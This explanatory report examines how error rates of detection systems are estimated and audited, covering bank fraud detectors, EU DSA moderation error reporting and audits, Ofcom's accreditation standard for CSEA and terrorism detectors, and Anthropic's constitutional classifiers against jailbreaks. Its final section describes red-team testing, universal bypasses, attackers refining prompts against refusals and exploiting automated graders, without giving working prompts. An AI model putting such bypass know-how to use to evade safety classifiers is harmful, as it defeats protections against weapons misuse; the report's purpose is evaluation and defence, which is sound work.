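The calculation assumes independence, meaning that A is equally likely to catch an attack whether or not B catches it. Two detectors trained on the same past cases will probably miss the same kinds of attack. Suppose there were 200 attacks, and 80 of them used a method that neither detector can recognise. The counts could still be 80, 60 and 40, and the estimate would still be 120.

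An auditor can show how much depends on this assumption by multiplying the estimated number missed by both by an odds ratio, θ. This is the odds that A catches an attack that B caught, divided by the odds that A catches one that B missed. Independence means that θ is 1. A caught 40 attacks that B missed, and B caught 20 that A missed, so

missed by both = θ × (40 × 20) / 40 = 20θ.

| θ | Missed by both | Total attacks | Share that at least one detector caught |
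|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 83% |
| 3 | 60 | 160 | 62% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The counts can't reveal which row is right, so an auditor should report the range.

A bank could reduce the problem by comparing very different detectors, such as its software and its branch staff. U.S. Bank's employees flagged some of the transfers that never reached its software, though the bank didn't investigate those referrals until 2013. But if staff report only what they think the software has missed, the two will flag too few of the same transfers, and the estimated total will be too high.

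### When reviewers mislabel the sample

Every method so far relies on reviewers to decide which items are bad. They can overlook a bad item or mislabel a good one as bad. When misses are rare, good items mislabeled as bad can easily outnumber them.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, adjusts for both errors. It needs the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of bad items they recognise) and specificity (the share of innocent items they correctly clear):

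true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose reviewers with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity examine 3,000 passed items and label 33 as misses. The apparent rate is 1.1%, which would mean 11,000 misses in a million items and a recall of about 4% for a detector that caught 500. The corrected rate is (0.011 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or about 0.11%, which means about 1,100 misses and a recall of 31%. About 30 of the 33 apparent misses are innocent items that the reviewers mislabelled.

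The corrected figure is very sensitive to the reviewers' specificity. If specificity is 98.9%, the formula gives no misses, but if it is 99.2%, the formula gives about 3,400 misses and a recall of 13%. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would have to test the reviewers on about 38,000 items already known to be innocent.

Having experts re-examine the 33 apparent misses is much easier, and it removes most of the false ones without a formula. That leaves only the bad items that reviewers overlooked. To account for these, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the upper bound on misses by the reviewers' lowest plausible sensitivity. If that is 80%, the recall guaranteed by a clean sample of 3,000 falls from 33% to 29%.

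An AI model could label 105,000 items far more cheaply than people could. At 99% specificity, it would wrongly flag about 1,050 of them, which people could then check. If it caught 80% of bad items, the auditor would need about 131,000 items instead of 105,000 to show 95% recall. But it has to catch 80% of the attacks that the detector missed, and if its training data resembles the detector's, its sensitivity on those attacks could be close to zero. The auditor should therefore test the model on known attacks that got past the detector, mixed into the sample so that neither the model nor the human reviewers can recognise them as tests.

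### Certifying automatic decisions on live payments

An elusion test applies to a fixed set of past items, but a fraud team must decide which of today's payments to approve without human review. Deng proposes continuously auditing a random share of all payments, including those the model would approve. Audit results are delayed because investigations and customer disputes take time.

The organisation sets a limit on the share of fraud among automatically approved payments. At each date, Deng's procedure considers up to 40 approval thresholds. For each, it uses the available audits to calculate an upper bound on the fraud rate, then adds the allowance for change since those audits. It authorises the highest threshold at which the total stays within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, analysts review everything. The procedure treats automatic blocking in the same way, with a limit on the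 share of legitimate payments among those blocked.

Testing many thresholds every day creates many chances of a false pass. Deng therefore divides a total risk of error, δ, among all the tests. The tests at date t share

6δ / (π² t²),

which shrinks over time so that the total never exceeds δ, however long the system runs. If the allowance for change is large enough and the audits are random, the probability of ever authorising an unsafe threshold is then at most δ.

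In one example from a set of online payments, the procedure used 6,643 audits, which were 15 days old on average and included 85 frauds. The upper bound was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the procedure authorised automatic approval. The model approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments, and analysts reviewed the other 490 plus 308 random audits. The allowance for change was zero. An allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day would have added 0.15 points to the bound and disqualified that threshold.

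Setting the allowance too low makes false authorisation much more likely. In a simulation where the fraud rate had risen slightly above the limit, a zero allowance led to false authorisation in up to 99.96% of runs, an allowance half the correct size in up to 61%, and the correct allowance in about 4%.

More auditing provides better evidence but uses analyst time that automation is supposed to save. For the online payments, analysts reviewed 27% of payments at a 5% audit rate, 23% at a 10% rate and 38% at a 30% rate. The 5% rate gave the procedure too little evidence, so more payments went to analysts than at the 10% rate.

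Deng's certificate doesn't guarantee a minimum recall. In the online payments test, the procedure automatically approved 84% of payments, and 1.4% of these were fraudulent, which is within the 2% limit. But only 3.7% of all payments were fraudulent, so the approved group contained nearly a third of the frauds (about 3,900 of 12,249). In a test on synthetic bank account applications, the procedure approved over 99% of them even with the largest allowance for change. Only 1.3% of the applications were fraudulent, so approving every one would have met the 2% limit. An organisation that wants to catch most fraud has to set the limit well below the base rate or certify recall separately.

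The certificate also counts every fraud equally, whatever the amount. In Deng's test on European card payments, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

These tests used public datasets with simulated audits and delays, so they don't show how real analysts would behave or whether the procedure would save money. Deng left out transactions without a known label from a bitcoin dataset, although a real system would have to decide on them too. The guarantee fails if analysts choose which payments to audit, because the audited payments would no longer represent the rest. A bank using the method would have to keep investigating some payments at random, even when they looked ordinary and its investigators had a backlog of alerts.

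## Online content detection: EU platform audits and the UK accuracy standard

Social media companies in the European Union must publish an error rate for their moderation software, whereas a bank can share its estimate of missed payments with only its regulators. The largest social media companies must also hire an auditor every year. In the United Kingdom, a detection tool must be accredited before the regulator can order a platform to use it. Neither the EU's rules nor the UK's draft standard sets a maximum error rate.

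### Many error rates for one classifier

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires providers that use software to moderate content automatically to report its purpose, the safeguards they apply, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Providers have had to report at least once a year since February 2024, according to the European Commission. Small firms are exempt unless their platform is very large.

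Article 15 doesn't explain how to calculate an error rate. Suppose a platform receives ten million posts in a month, of which 10,000 are illegal. Its classifier removes 8,000 posts, 6,000 of them illegal and 2,000 innocent. Users appeal against 400 removals, and the platform reverses 200. The platform could defend any of these figures as its rate of error:

| What the platform measures | Calculation | "Error rate" |
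|---|---|---|
| Innocent posts removed, as a share of innocent posts | 2,000 / 9,990,000 | 0.02% |
| Wrong decisions, as a share of all posts | 6,000 / 10,000,000 | 0.06% |
| Removals reversed on appeal, as a share of removals | 200 / 8,000 | 2.5% |
| Innocent posts removed, as a share of removals | 2,000 / 8,000 | 25% |
| Illegal posts missed, as a share of illegal posts | 4,000 / 10,000 | 40% |
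| Successful appeals, as a share of appeals | 200 / 400 | 50% |

Even two platforms that choose the same row can't safely compare their figures. If the same classifier ran on a service with 100,000 illegal posts among its ten million, it would remove about 60,000 illegal posts and still about 2,000 innocent ones. The share of wrong removals would fall from 25% to about 3%, although the classifier hadn't improved. Platforms also ban different things, and a nudity rule is easier to apply consistently than a harassment rule.

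Appeals are a poor source for the figure, even though the platform already has the data, because a platform can lower its reversal rate by making appeals harder to file, and nobody appeals against a decision to leave an illegal post up. In 2019 independent experts whom Facebook had commissioned told it to publish precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall. They also wanted it to publish appeal reversals, but not as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook's reply was non-committal, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, which finds that such metrics still rarely appear in companies' transparency reports.

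An analysis by HIIG, a German internet research institute, found that each platform had interpreted the reporting rules differently. Platforms often reported moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions as separate totals, without showing how they related. If a platform reports 200 reversals but not how many concerned automatic removals, a reader can't calculate even the appeal figure in the table.

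The European Commission has since introduced a common template for transparency reports. Its announcement, *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, cites the volume of moderation decisions in areas such as scams and cyber violence as one thing people can now compare. Volume is a poor guide to accuracy, though, because a platform that reports twice as many scam removals as its rival may have a better classifier, more scams or more false alarms.

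The template's categories also match those in the DSA Transparency Database, where platforms file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, so outsiders can check a platform's transparency reports against its database entries. *Trading nuance for scale?* cites research showing that X claimed in its database entries to moderate only by hand, while its transparency reports acknowledged automated tools. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) makes the same comparison for Instagram and treats inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. A contradiction proves that at least one account is wrong or incomplete, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, because a platform that miscounts its errors could copy the same wrong number into both places.

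### What the yearly audit can verify

Zornetta (2026) considers the audit requirement one of the DSA's most significant innovations because platform transparency reports have long had a reputation as public relations. Under Article 37, a service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit each year once the Commission has designated it as very large. Google (2025) describes the process in its response to an audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the audit method. It requires auditors to reach a reasonable level of assurance, as accountants do in an examination, and covers materiality (how large a deviation must be to affect the conclusion) and tests of algorithmic systems.

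The published reports look much like other attestation reports. The 2025 audit report for Google Play begins with a statement in which managers accept responsibility for the processes and controls behind the service's compliance (Google, 2025). X's report covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and includes a management statement, conclusions for each applicable part of an article, and an appendix listing the auditor's tests with their nature, timing and results (X, 2025). That appendix is the place to look for evidence about a classifier, because the audit covers many obligations that don't involve one.

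An auditor can check an Article 15 error rate in three increasingly thorough ways. The simplest is to confirm that the platform published one. The auditor can also recalculate the rate from the platform's records, which would catch an arithmetic mistake or a missing month but would repeat any mistakes in the platform's labels. The auditor can catch labeling mistakes only by judging the posts again.

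Suppose a platform reports that 2% of its automatic removals were wrong, based on its own review of 5,000 of them. An auditor draws 300 of the 5,000 at random, has independent reviewers label them, and finds 15 wrong removals, or 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8%, so the platform's figure is probably too low. The auditor would still want to know why the two sets of reviewers disagreed, since the platform's staff may have read an ambiguous rule more strictly.

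Whether a misstatement is material can depend on whether the auditor measures it against the accuracy rate or the error rate. If a platform reported a 2% error rate and the true rate were 2.5%, it would have overstated its accuracy by only half a percentage point (98% instead of 97.5%), but it would have made 25% more wrong removals than it reported. An auditor who measures the deviation against accuracy will accept misstatements that users whose posts were wrongly removed would consider large, so the audit report should specify which rate the tolerance applies to.

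Misses are harder to verify, as they are for banks. In the earlier example, a random sample of 3,000 passed posts would contain only about one of the 4,000 illegal posts that the classifier missed. Checking a claim about wrongful removals is far cheaper, so an auditor with a limited budget has a reason to check only that.

Article 15 is a duty to report, so a platform that honestly published a 40% miss rate could satisfy it, just as a SOC 2 supplier can satisfy a control that only requires the classifier to be switched on. An auditor examining the DSA's separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks could ask whether a 40% miss rate is good enough, but would need a criterion that Article 15 doesn't supply.

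### Do platforms get the audits they pay for?

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, so critics worry that it will choose a lenient one. X is their main example. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than auditors of other platforms and reached unfavourable findings on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired BDO for the second round. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) accuses X of changing auditors instead of working on FTI's recommendations, and asks how seriously the Commission takes the audits.

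X's change of auditor makes the two audit rounds hard to compare. If a conclusion improves when the auditor changes, an outsider needs the test procedures from both reports to tell whether the platform fixed the problem or the new auditor tested it less thoroughly. The change doesn't prove that X was looking for a more favorable opinion, since companies also change auditors over price or expertise.

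The first round of audits is some evidence that auditors don't approve whatever their clients do. Auditors examined 19 services in 2024, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But a negative conclusion may concern a late notice or a missing document, so these conclusions don't show that auditors assessed classifiers strictly. Not every platform publishes its audit report on time, either. KPMG (2026) left Temu and XNXX out of its comparison because neither had published a report by December 2025.

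The audits offer reasonable assurance, so the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, overstates what they can do when it describes them as a critical mechanism for guaranteeing that platforms manage systemic risks effectively. The audits could still be valuable if they gave regulators leads to follow, and FTI's findings about X evidently overlapped with matters the Commission thought worth investigating.

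### Accrediting a tool before anyone must use it

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can issue a Technology Notice requiring a platform to use particular software to find terrorism content in public posts, or child sexual abuse material in public or private ones. Because a notice could affect millions of innocent users, Parliament allowed Ofcom to require only "accredited" technology, which has met minimum standards of accuracy that a government minister approves after taking Ofcom's advice. For child abuse material, Ofcom can instead order a platform to use its best endeavours to develop or find a tool that meets the standards.

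The Act doesn't define accuracy. In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices Consultation* proposed an audit-based assessment, in which developers would submit evidence about how they had built and tested a tool, and Ofcom or a body it appointed would grade that evidence. Ofcom also asked whether tools that passed should then undergo independent performance testing, with all tools of the same kind run on the same data. It suggested sorting tools into ten groups for this testing, based on whether they detect terrorism or child abuse content and whether they work on hashes (digital fingerprints of known files), images, text, web addresses or video.

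A test needs a pass mark, and the obvious choice is a fixed one. Ofcom gave 95% precision and 75% recall as an example, then argued against fixing any such numbers:

- At accreditation, nobody knows how a platform will use the tool. One that sends its alerts to human reviewers can tolerate more false alarms than one that deletes posts automatically.
- The minister might need a separate threshold for each combination of tool, type of content and use.
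- A tool can reach 75% precision on one dataset and much less on another.
- Developers and experts haven't agreed on an acceptable level. A limit that is too high could leave Ofcom with no accredited tools, and one that is too low would let poor tools through.

A minister who required 95% precision without specifying the test data would be requiring almost nothing, because precision depends on the share of items that are illegal. Suppose a tool achieves 95% precision and 75% recall on a test set in which half the items are illegal. It must wrongly flag about 4% of the legal items. On a platform where one item in 1,000 is illegal, the tool would catch 0.75 illegal items and flag about 39 legal ones in every 1,000 items, so its precision would be about 2%.

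This is a good reason to tie a threshold to a particular dataset, as Ofcom says anyone setting one should, but not to go without a threshold. Biometric certifiers use a list of fakes, a fixed number of attempts and a published limit, even though none of these represents all the attacks a phone will face. Ofcom's point about deployment is stronger, but a minister could still set a low minimum that any sensible deployment would exceed, and leave stricter requirements to the individual order.

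### Marking tools against each other

Ofcom's alternative to a fixed threshold was to compare tools with one another. Its main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A tool with 95% precision and 75% recall has an F1 score of about 0.84, and so does a tool with 75% precision and 95% recall. The second tool misses 5% of illegal content, compared with 25% for the first, but 25% of its alerts are false, compared with 5%. Ofcom therefore proposed that a tool should also pass on at least one other measure, which could be speed rather than precision.

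Ofcom consulted on two ways to set the cutoff. Under the first, a tool would have to score above the 75th percentile of the tools in the previous testing period. Under the second, it could score no more than 10% below the best tool from that period, so a best F1 score of 0.90 would put the cutoff at 0.81.

Both methods adapt as technology improves, and neither requires a minister to estimate what is achievable. But they compare a tool with its competitors rather than with what users can tolerate. A tool scoring 0.27 would pass the second method's F1 test if the best tool scored only 0.30, while the first method would fail about three quarters of tools even if all of them were excellent. Some participants in an Ofcom workshop had already worried that designing standards around emerging tools would draw attention away from which outcomes were acceptable.

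### The standard without the test

Ofcom dropped independent testing from its final advice in May 2026. Its draft standard, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026; CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse), relies on the audit-based assessment alone. It groups its objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Assessors give each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and none if the evidence is missing or appears misleading, then convert the totals to scores out of 100.

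| | December 2024 proposal | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for performance metrics | None | 80 |
| Minimum for every other objective | None | 40 |
| Minimum for each principle | 50 | 60 |
| Minimum overall | 60 | 60 |
| Independent performance testing | Possible second stage | None |

The new draft is stricter about evidence. If Ofcom asks five questions about performance metrics, a developer with robust answers to three and limited answers to two gets 17 of 25 points, or 68%, and fails. A developer with four robust answers passes with 80% even if the fifth answer earns nothing.

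The minimum of 40 for each objective is easier to meet. One objective covers attempts to evade the tool, such as slightly altering an image. A developer facing five questions on it could reach 40 with robust answers to two and no usable evidence on the other three. The tool would then need better marks on the other robustness objectives to bring the principle up to 60, but secure development practices and reliable operation on old phones can't compensate for being easy for offenders to evade.

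The points also measure the quality of the evidence, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that the tool catches 80% of illegal content. The draft requires developers to evaluate the false alarm rate along with "other appropriate performance metrics", and to show that the tool can detect the content and suits its intended environment. It sets no maximum false alarm rate and doesn't explicitly require a miss rate. A developer could in principle earn full marks for carefully documenting that its tool catches 30% of terrorist videos, if the assessor agreed that this suited the tool's purpose.

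### Objections to having no number

The National Crime Agency, which investigates child abuse, wanted test datasets with stated proportions of illegal and innocent material, and said that testing all tools on the same real material could help build trust. Videntifier, which makes matching software, suggested a standard test database. Ofcom replied that even if it required developers to use a particular dataset, it could not easily tell whether they had run the test honestly or processed the data to improve the result. This is a fair objection to letting developers test their own tools, and a strong argument for the independent test that Ofcom had just rejected.

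Ofcom cited cost as one reason for rejecting it. Developers apply voluntarily, and an expensive, complicated test might deter them and leave few accredited tools. Ofcom plans to consider independent compatibility testing before it orders a particular platform to use a tool. This would be more informative than a general test because testers would know the platform and its content. But under the guidance, Ofcom decides case by case whether such a test is appropriate, so it could order a platform to use a tool whose error rates only the developer has measured.

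Other objections concern innocent people. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warned that a false alarm could wrongly associate someone with terrorism or child abuse, and called for a robust minimum standard. The blog b2fxxx (2025) asked for a higher accuracy threshold because false alarms could overwhelm the police and lead to wrongful accusations. Ofcom responded to such concerns by requiring the developer's false alarm rate as evidence and promising to consider it again before issuing an order. This does not ensure that the rate is low.

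Lawyers also object to standards built on broad principles. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, which concerns a separate set of Ofcom rules for detection software, argues that a measure must be "prescribed by law" before the question of proportionality arises. If a platform can't tell from the rules how many false alarms are too many, its users can't predict when software will remove their lawful posts. Numerical limits would help, although a precise limit measured on the wrong dataset would give only the appearance of certainty.

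The government published the final standard, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September 2026. Ofcom couldn't issue Technology Notices until then, and Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026) records that Ofcom had issued none by February. In May Ofcom still hadn't decided whether to run the accreditation itself or appoint someone else.

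Meanwhile, Ofcom has used its other powers to require detection. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that rules Ofcom finalised in November would, if Parliament approves them, make large platforms look for new child abuse images in public posts from February 2027. New images have no stored fingerprint to match, so platforms will need software that estimates statistically whether an image shows abuse.

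### Auditing an organisation or accrediting a tool

An EU auditor examines a running service, including the platform's chosen threshold, human reviewers and appeals process, while a UK assessor examines a product that may not yet be in use anywhere. They could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same software without either making a mistake.

Suppose a tool flags 800 of 1,000 illegal posts along with 800 innocent ones. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 50%. Human reviewers then check every alert, correctly clearing 90% of the innocent posts and wrongly clearing 5% of the illegal ones. The platform removes 760 illegal posts and 80 innocent ones, so the whole process has 76% recall and about 90% precision. A regulator needs the tool's own figures to choose between tools, but the figures for the whole process measure the effect on users. The National Crime Agency similarly suggested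 to Ofcom that assessors might have to examine a company's whole process, since several tools can influence the result.

Accrediting a tool at least establishes what the assessor examined. Cyacomb, another maker of detection software, argued that Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general and spare each developer a separate application. Ofcom refused. That was probably right, because two products that both match hashes can differ in how much an image can change before they stop recognising it, and a certificate for the whole category would hide this difference. A product can also change after it is accredited. Cyacomb asked which updates would end an accreditation, and Ofcom deferred the question of how updates would affect re-accreditation until it sets up the scheme. Airport regulators had to answer the same question for scanners in the 1990s.

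X asked for continuous evaluation on its own platform instead of on hypothetical services. Ofcom answered that it can't do this at accreditation because it doesn't yet know which service will use the tool. A yearly audit like the EU's could fill that gap if the auditor measured the tool's errors on live posts. If the accreditation included real test results, the auditor could compare the two. An auditor who found 80% recall in the accreditation file and 50% on the platform would have a reason to investigate the threshold, the content or a recent update.

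Google asked Ofcom to accept the metrics that platforms already track under the DSA, and Ofcom agreed that these could be useful evidence for accreditation. This would save developers money, but a DSA error rate may describe several tools and their human reviewers together, and it could be any of the six error rates in the table. Ofcom warned in its consultation against relying on another organisation's results without a detailed understanding of the test data. An applicant who submits a DSA figure should therefore have to supply the underlying counts, the definition of an error and a sample of the labelled posts.

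## AI developers' misuse classifiers: attack testing and outside review

Ofcom chose not to require independent tests of detection software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, pays outsiders to try to break the classifiers that detect dangerous requests to its models, and publishes some of the results. Some tests used a fixed set of attacks, and others let people invent new ones. The two kinds of test gave very different impressions of how well similar classifiers worked.

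### How the classifiers work

Developers train AI models to refuse requests for help with, say, chemical weapons, but users can sometimes get around this training with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks or bypasses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that serve as a second safeguard.

The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules for what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. To train the classifiers, Anthropic has an AI model write requests and answers that the rules allow and ones they block. It then rewrites these in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds many harmless examples. One classifier checks each user's request. Another checks the answer while the model is writing it, and cuts it off if its score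 passes a threshold.

An auditor can read the constitution to see what the classifiers should block, but it doesn't specify how often they must succeed. Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal bypasses, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell whether the answers are right, so one leaked answer helps much less than a method that works reliably.

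They illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. Assuming independence favors the defender, though, because a method that works on one step will often work on the next.

### The tests of early 2025

For the first public test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and had at least three blocked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

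Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate comes from usage logs, calibrated with participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it against 10,000 computer-generated attacks. According to the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

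Sharma and colleagues were careful to discard attacks that didn't work on an unprotected model, as biometric laboratories discard bad fakes, and to set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training data. But they chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks in their dataset as possible, within limits on false alarms. If the published result relied on some of the same attacks, it overstates the classifiers' performance, though probably only slightly, because there were only two thresholds and thousands of attacks.

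In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers that screened for chemical weapons content. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal bypass and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

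### Why the miss rate doesn't limit an attacker

With 440 misses in 10,000 attacks, the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is about 4.7%. This estimate is precise for attacks drawn from the same collection, but someone who is trying to beat the classifier could succeed more often.

An attacker who tries 20 different methods, each with an independent 4.4% chance of working, has about a 59% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. As in spoofing tests, an average of 4.4% could also include a few methods that nearly always work, though Sharma and colleagues found that no single transformation of the text got the model to answer all ten of their test questions.

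Attackers can also learn from each refusal by changing one part of the prompt, checking whether the classifier still blocks it, and keeping the changes that help. A fixed test set doesn't test for this, because its attacks were finished before the test began.

The miss rate can also exaggerate the danger. The automated test counted an attack as successful if the answer covered a quarter of the relevant topics, whereas the prototype's human testers needed half the detail for each answer. Some bypasses also make the model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may get bad advice. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two bypasses cut a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

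### Measuring the effort to find a bypass

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic improved on the 2025 design. Their systems classify a model's answer together with the request, whereas the earlier system classified the answer without the request. To save money, the later versions run a cheap classifier on all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. In the final version, the cheap classifier is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity.

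Anthropic paid people to attack each system. It counted a bypass as serious if the system answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Judges request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
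| Adds a cheap first stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| First stage reads internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system were as easy to break as the earliest one, testers would find about 3.7 serious bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the third system, they would find one or none nearly half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems, so the tests weren't identical.

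The final system also reduces false alarms by much less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own implementation of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Its main advantage is that it needs only 3.5% as much computing as the earlier design.

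"Hours to a bypass" can mean the time a successful attacker spent or the total time all testers spent. The person who found the one serious bypass of the final system reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. The first figure leaves out everyone who failed, and the second measures how much effort a company had to buy to find one flaw. The two figures could give readers very different impressions of the classifier, so an auditor should report both.

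### What "none found" supports

When testers find no bypass, an auditor can use a version of the zero-failure formula. If bypasses turn up at random at a constant rate, finding none in N hours of testing gives a 95% upper bound on that rate of about 3/N per hour. For the prototype's 4,720 hours, the bound is about one universal bypass per 1,600 hours. With the low estimate of 3,242 hours, it is about one per 1,100 hours.

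Given these figures, the two 2025 results, "none in thousands of hours" and "broken within a week", could come from equally strong classifiers. At one discovery per 1,600 hours, testers would have found about two universal bypasses in the public demo's 3,700 hours, and they found one clear case and one borderline case. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions differed.

The formula counts every tester's hours equally, though they clearly aren't equivalent. If only 5% of the 4,720 hours came from people skilled enough to find a universal bypass, those people worked 236 hours, and the test would rule out only rates above one bypass per 79 hours of their work. A company could make its classifier look stronger by recruiting many beginners.

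Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in the paid programme found a bypass that got the third system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal bypasses, using substantial effort and automated tools, so relying on the programme alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Rewards also affect who tries and how hard they try. Anthropic announced cash prizes two days into its public demo, and a participant first answered all eight questions on the sixth day. The prizes may have helped, but participants had also had more time to learn. A criminal gang might value a bypass at far more than $35,000, the largest bounty Cunningham and colleagues offered. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting attackers to be "motivated to try to circumvent our safety measures" because people can make money from cyberattacks.

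Human hours will become a less useful measure of the effort needed to find a bypass as AI does more of the searching. If software can make ten attempts in the time a person takes to make one, a bypass that once took 100 hours could take ten. An auditor should therefore record the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget as well as the hours. The auditor should also record the testers' access and previous experience, since these affect how long it takes to find a bypass.

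Attack tests depend on reliable grading. In the prototype test, many of the best results came from exploiting the automatic grader rather than beating the classifiers. In the public demo, the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Even that small share matters because a single submission can decide whether anyone has found a universal bypass.

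### Safety margins and patches

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with cybersecurity classifiers set to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this practice a safety margin. With this margin, a bypass that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches harmless material first. In the model's system card (its accompanying technical report), Anthropic called breaking these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

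Three days after the release, the US government restricted foreign access to the model because Amazon researchers had reported a bypass. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

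This suggests another useful measure, the time from a bypass's discovery to its repair. Here the government acted within three days of launch, and 18 more days passed before it lifted the restrictions. Some of that time went to discussions with the government, so it doesn't precisely measure how fast Anthropic can patch. The 99% figure covers only one technique, and the classifier might still miss a different one.

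Anthropic and the government seem to have judged the bypass's severity very differently. Anthropic says the bypass gave attackers nothing new because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Without an agreed scale for severity, an auditor couldn't say whether the safeguards had failed.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating bypasses at five levels, from informational to critical. The rating depends on how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The last two factors resemble the effort levels in biometric testing. Anthropic says a company may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

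The scale is sensible, but the same bypass can become less severe when other tools catch up, even if nobody fixes it. An auditor would need to record the date of each rating and the tools the company compared against. The wording of a company's claims also matters. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic says that it hasn't found evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". The second statement is weaker because a universal bypass might rate as high rather than critical.

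Companies also loosen classifiers after release. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If the model had been blocking 1,000 biology requests a day, it would now block about 150. Whether the miss rate rose depends on how many of the other 850 were harmful, which can't be determined from an attack test run in June, before the change.

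### What outside reviewers have seen

Anthropic gives two government bodies unusually deep access to its classifiers: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they received:

- prototypes of the classifiers before release
- models with full protection, partial protection and none
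- documents on the system's design, its known weaknesses and the detailed rules on forbidden content
- the classifiers' scores, as the testers worked

Some testers have access that a criminal would mostly lack. If they fail to break a classifier, that is much stronger evidence of its robustness than a beginner's failure. A successful attack by these testers doesn't show how long an outsider would take to break it.

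The government testers found several universal bypasses of Anthropic's safeguards, and one led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The testers also built software that gradually improved a weak attack until it became universal. An auditor who only counted misses on a fixed test would have found none of these problems.

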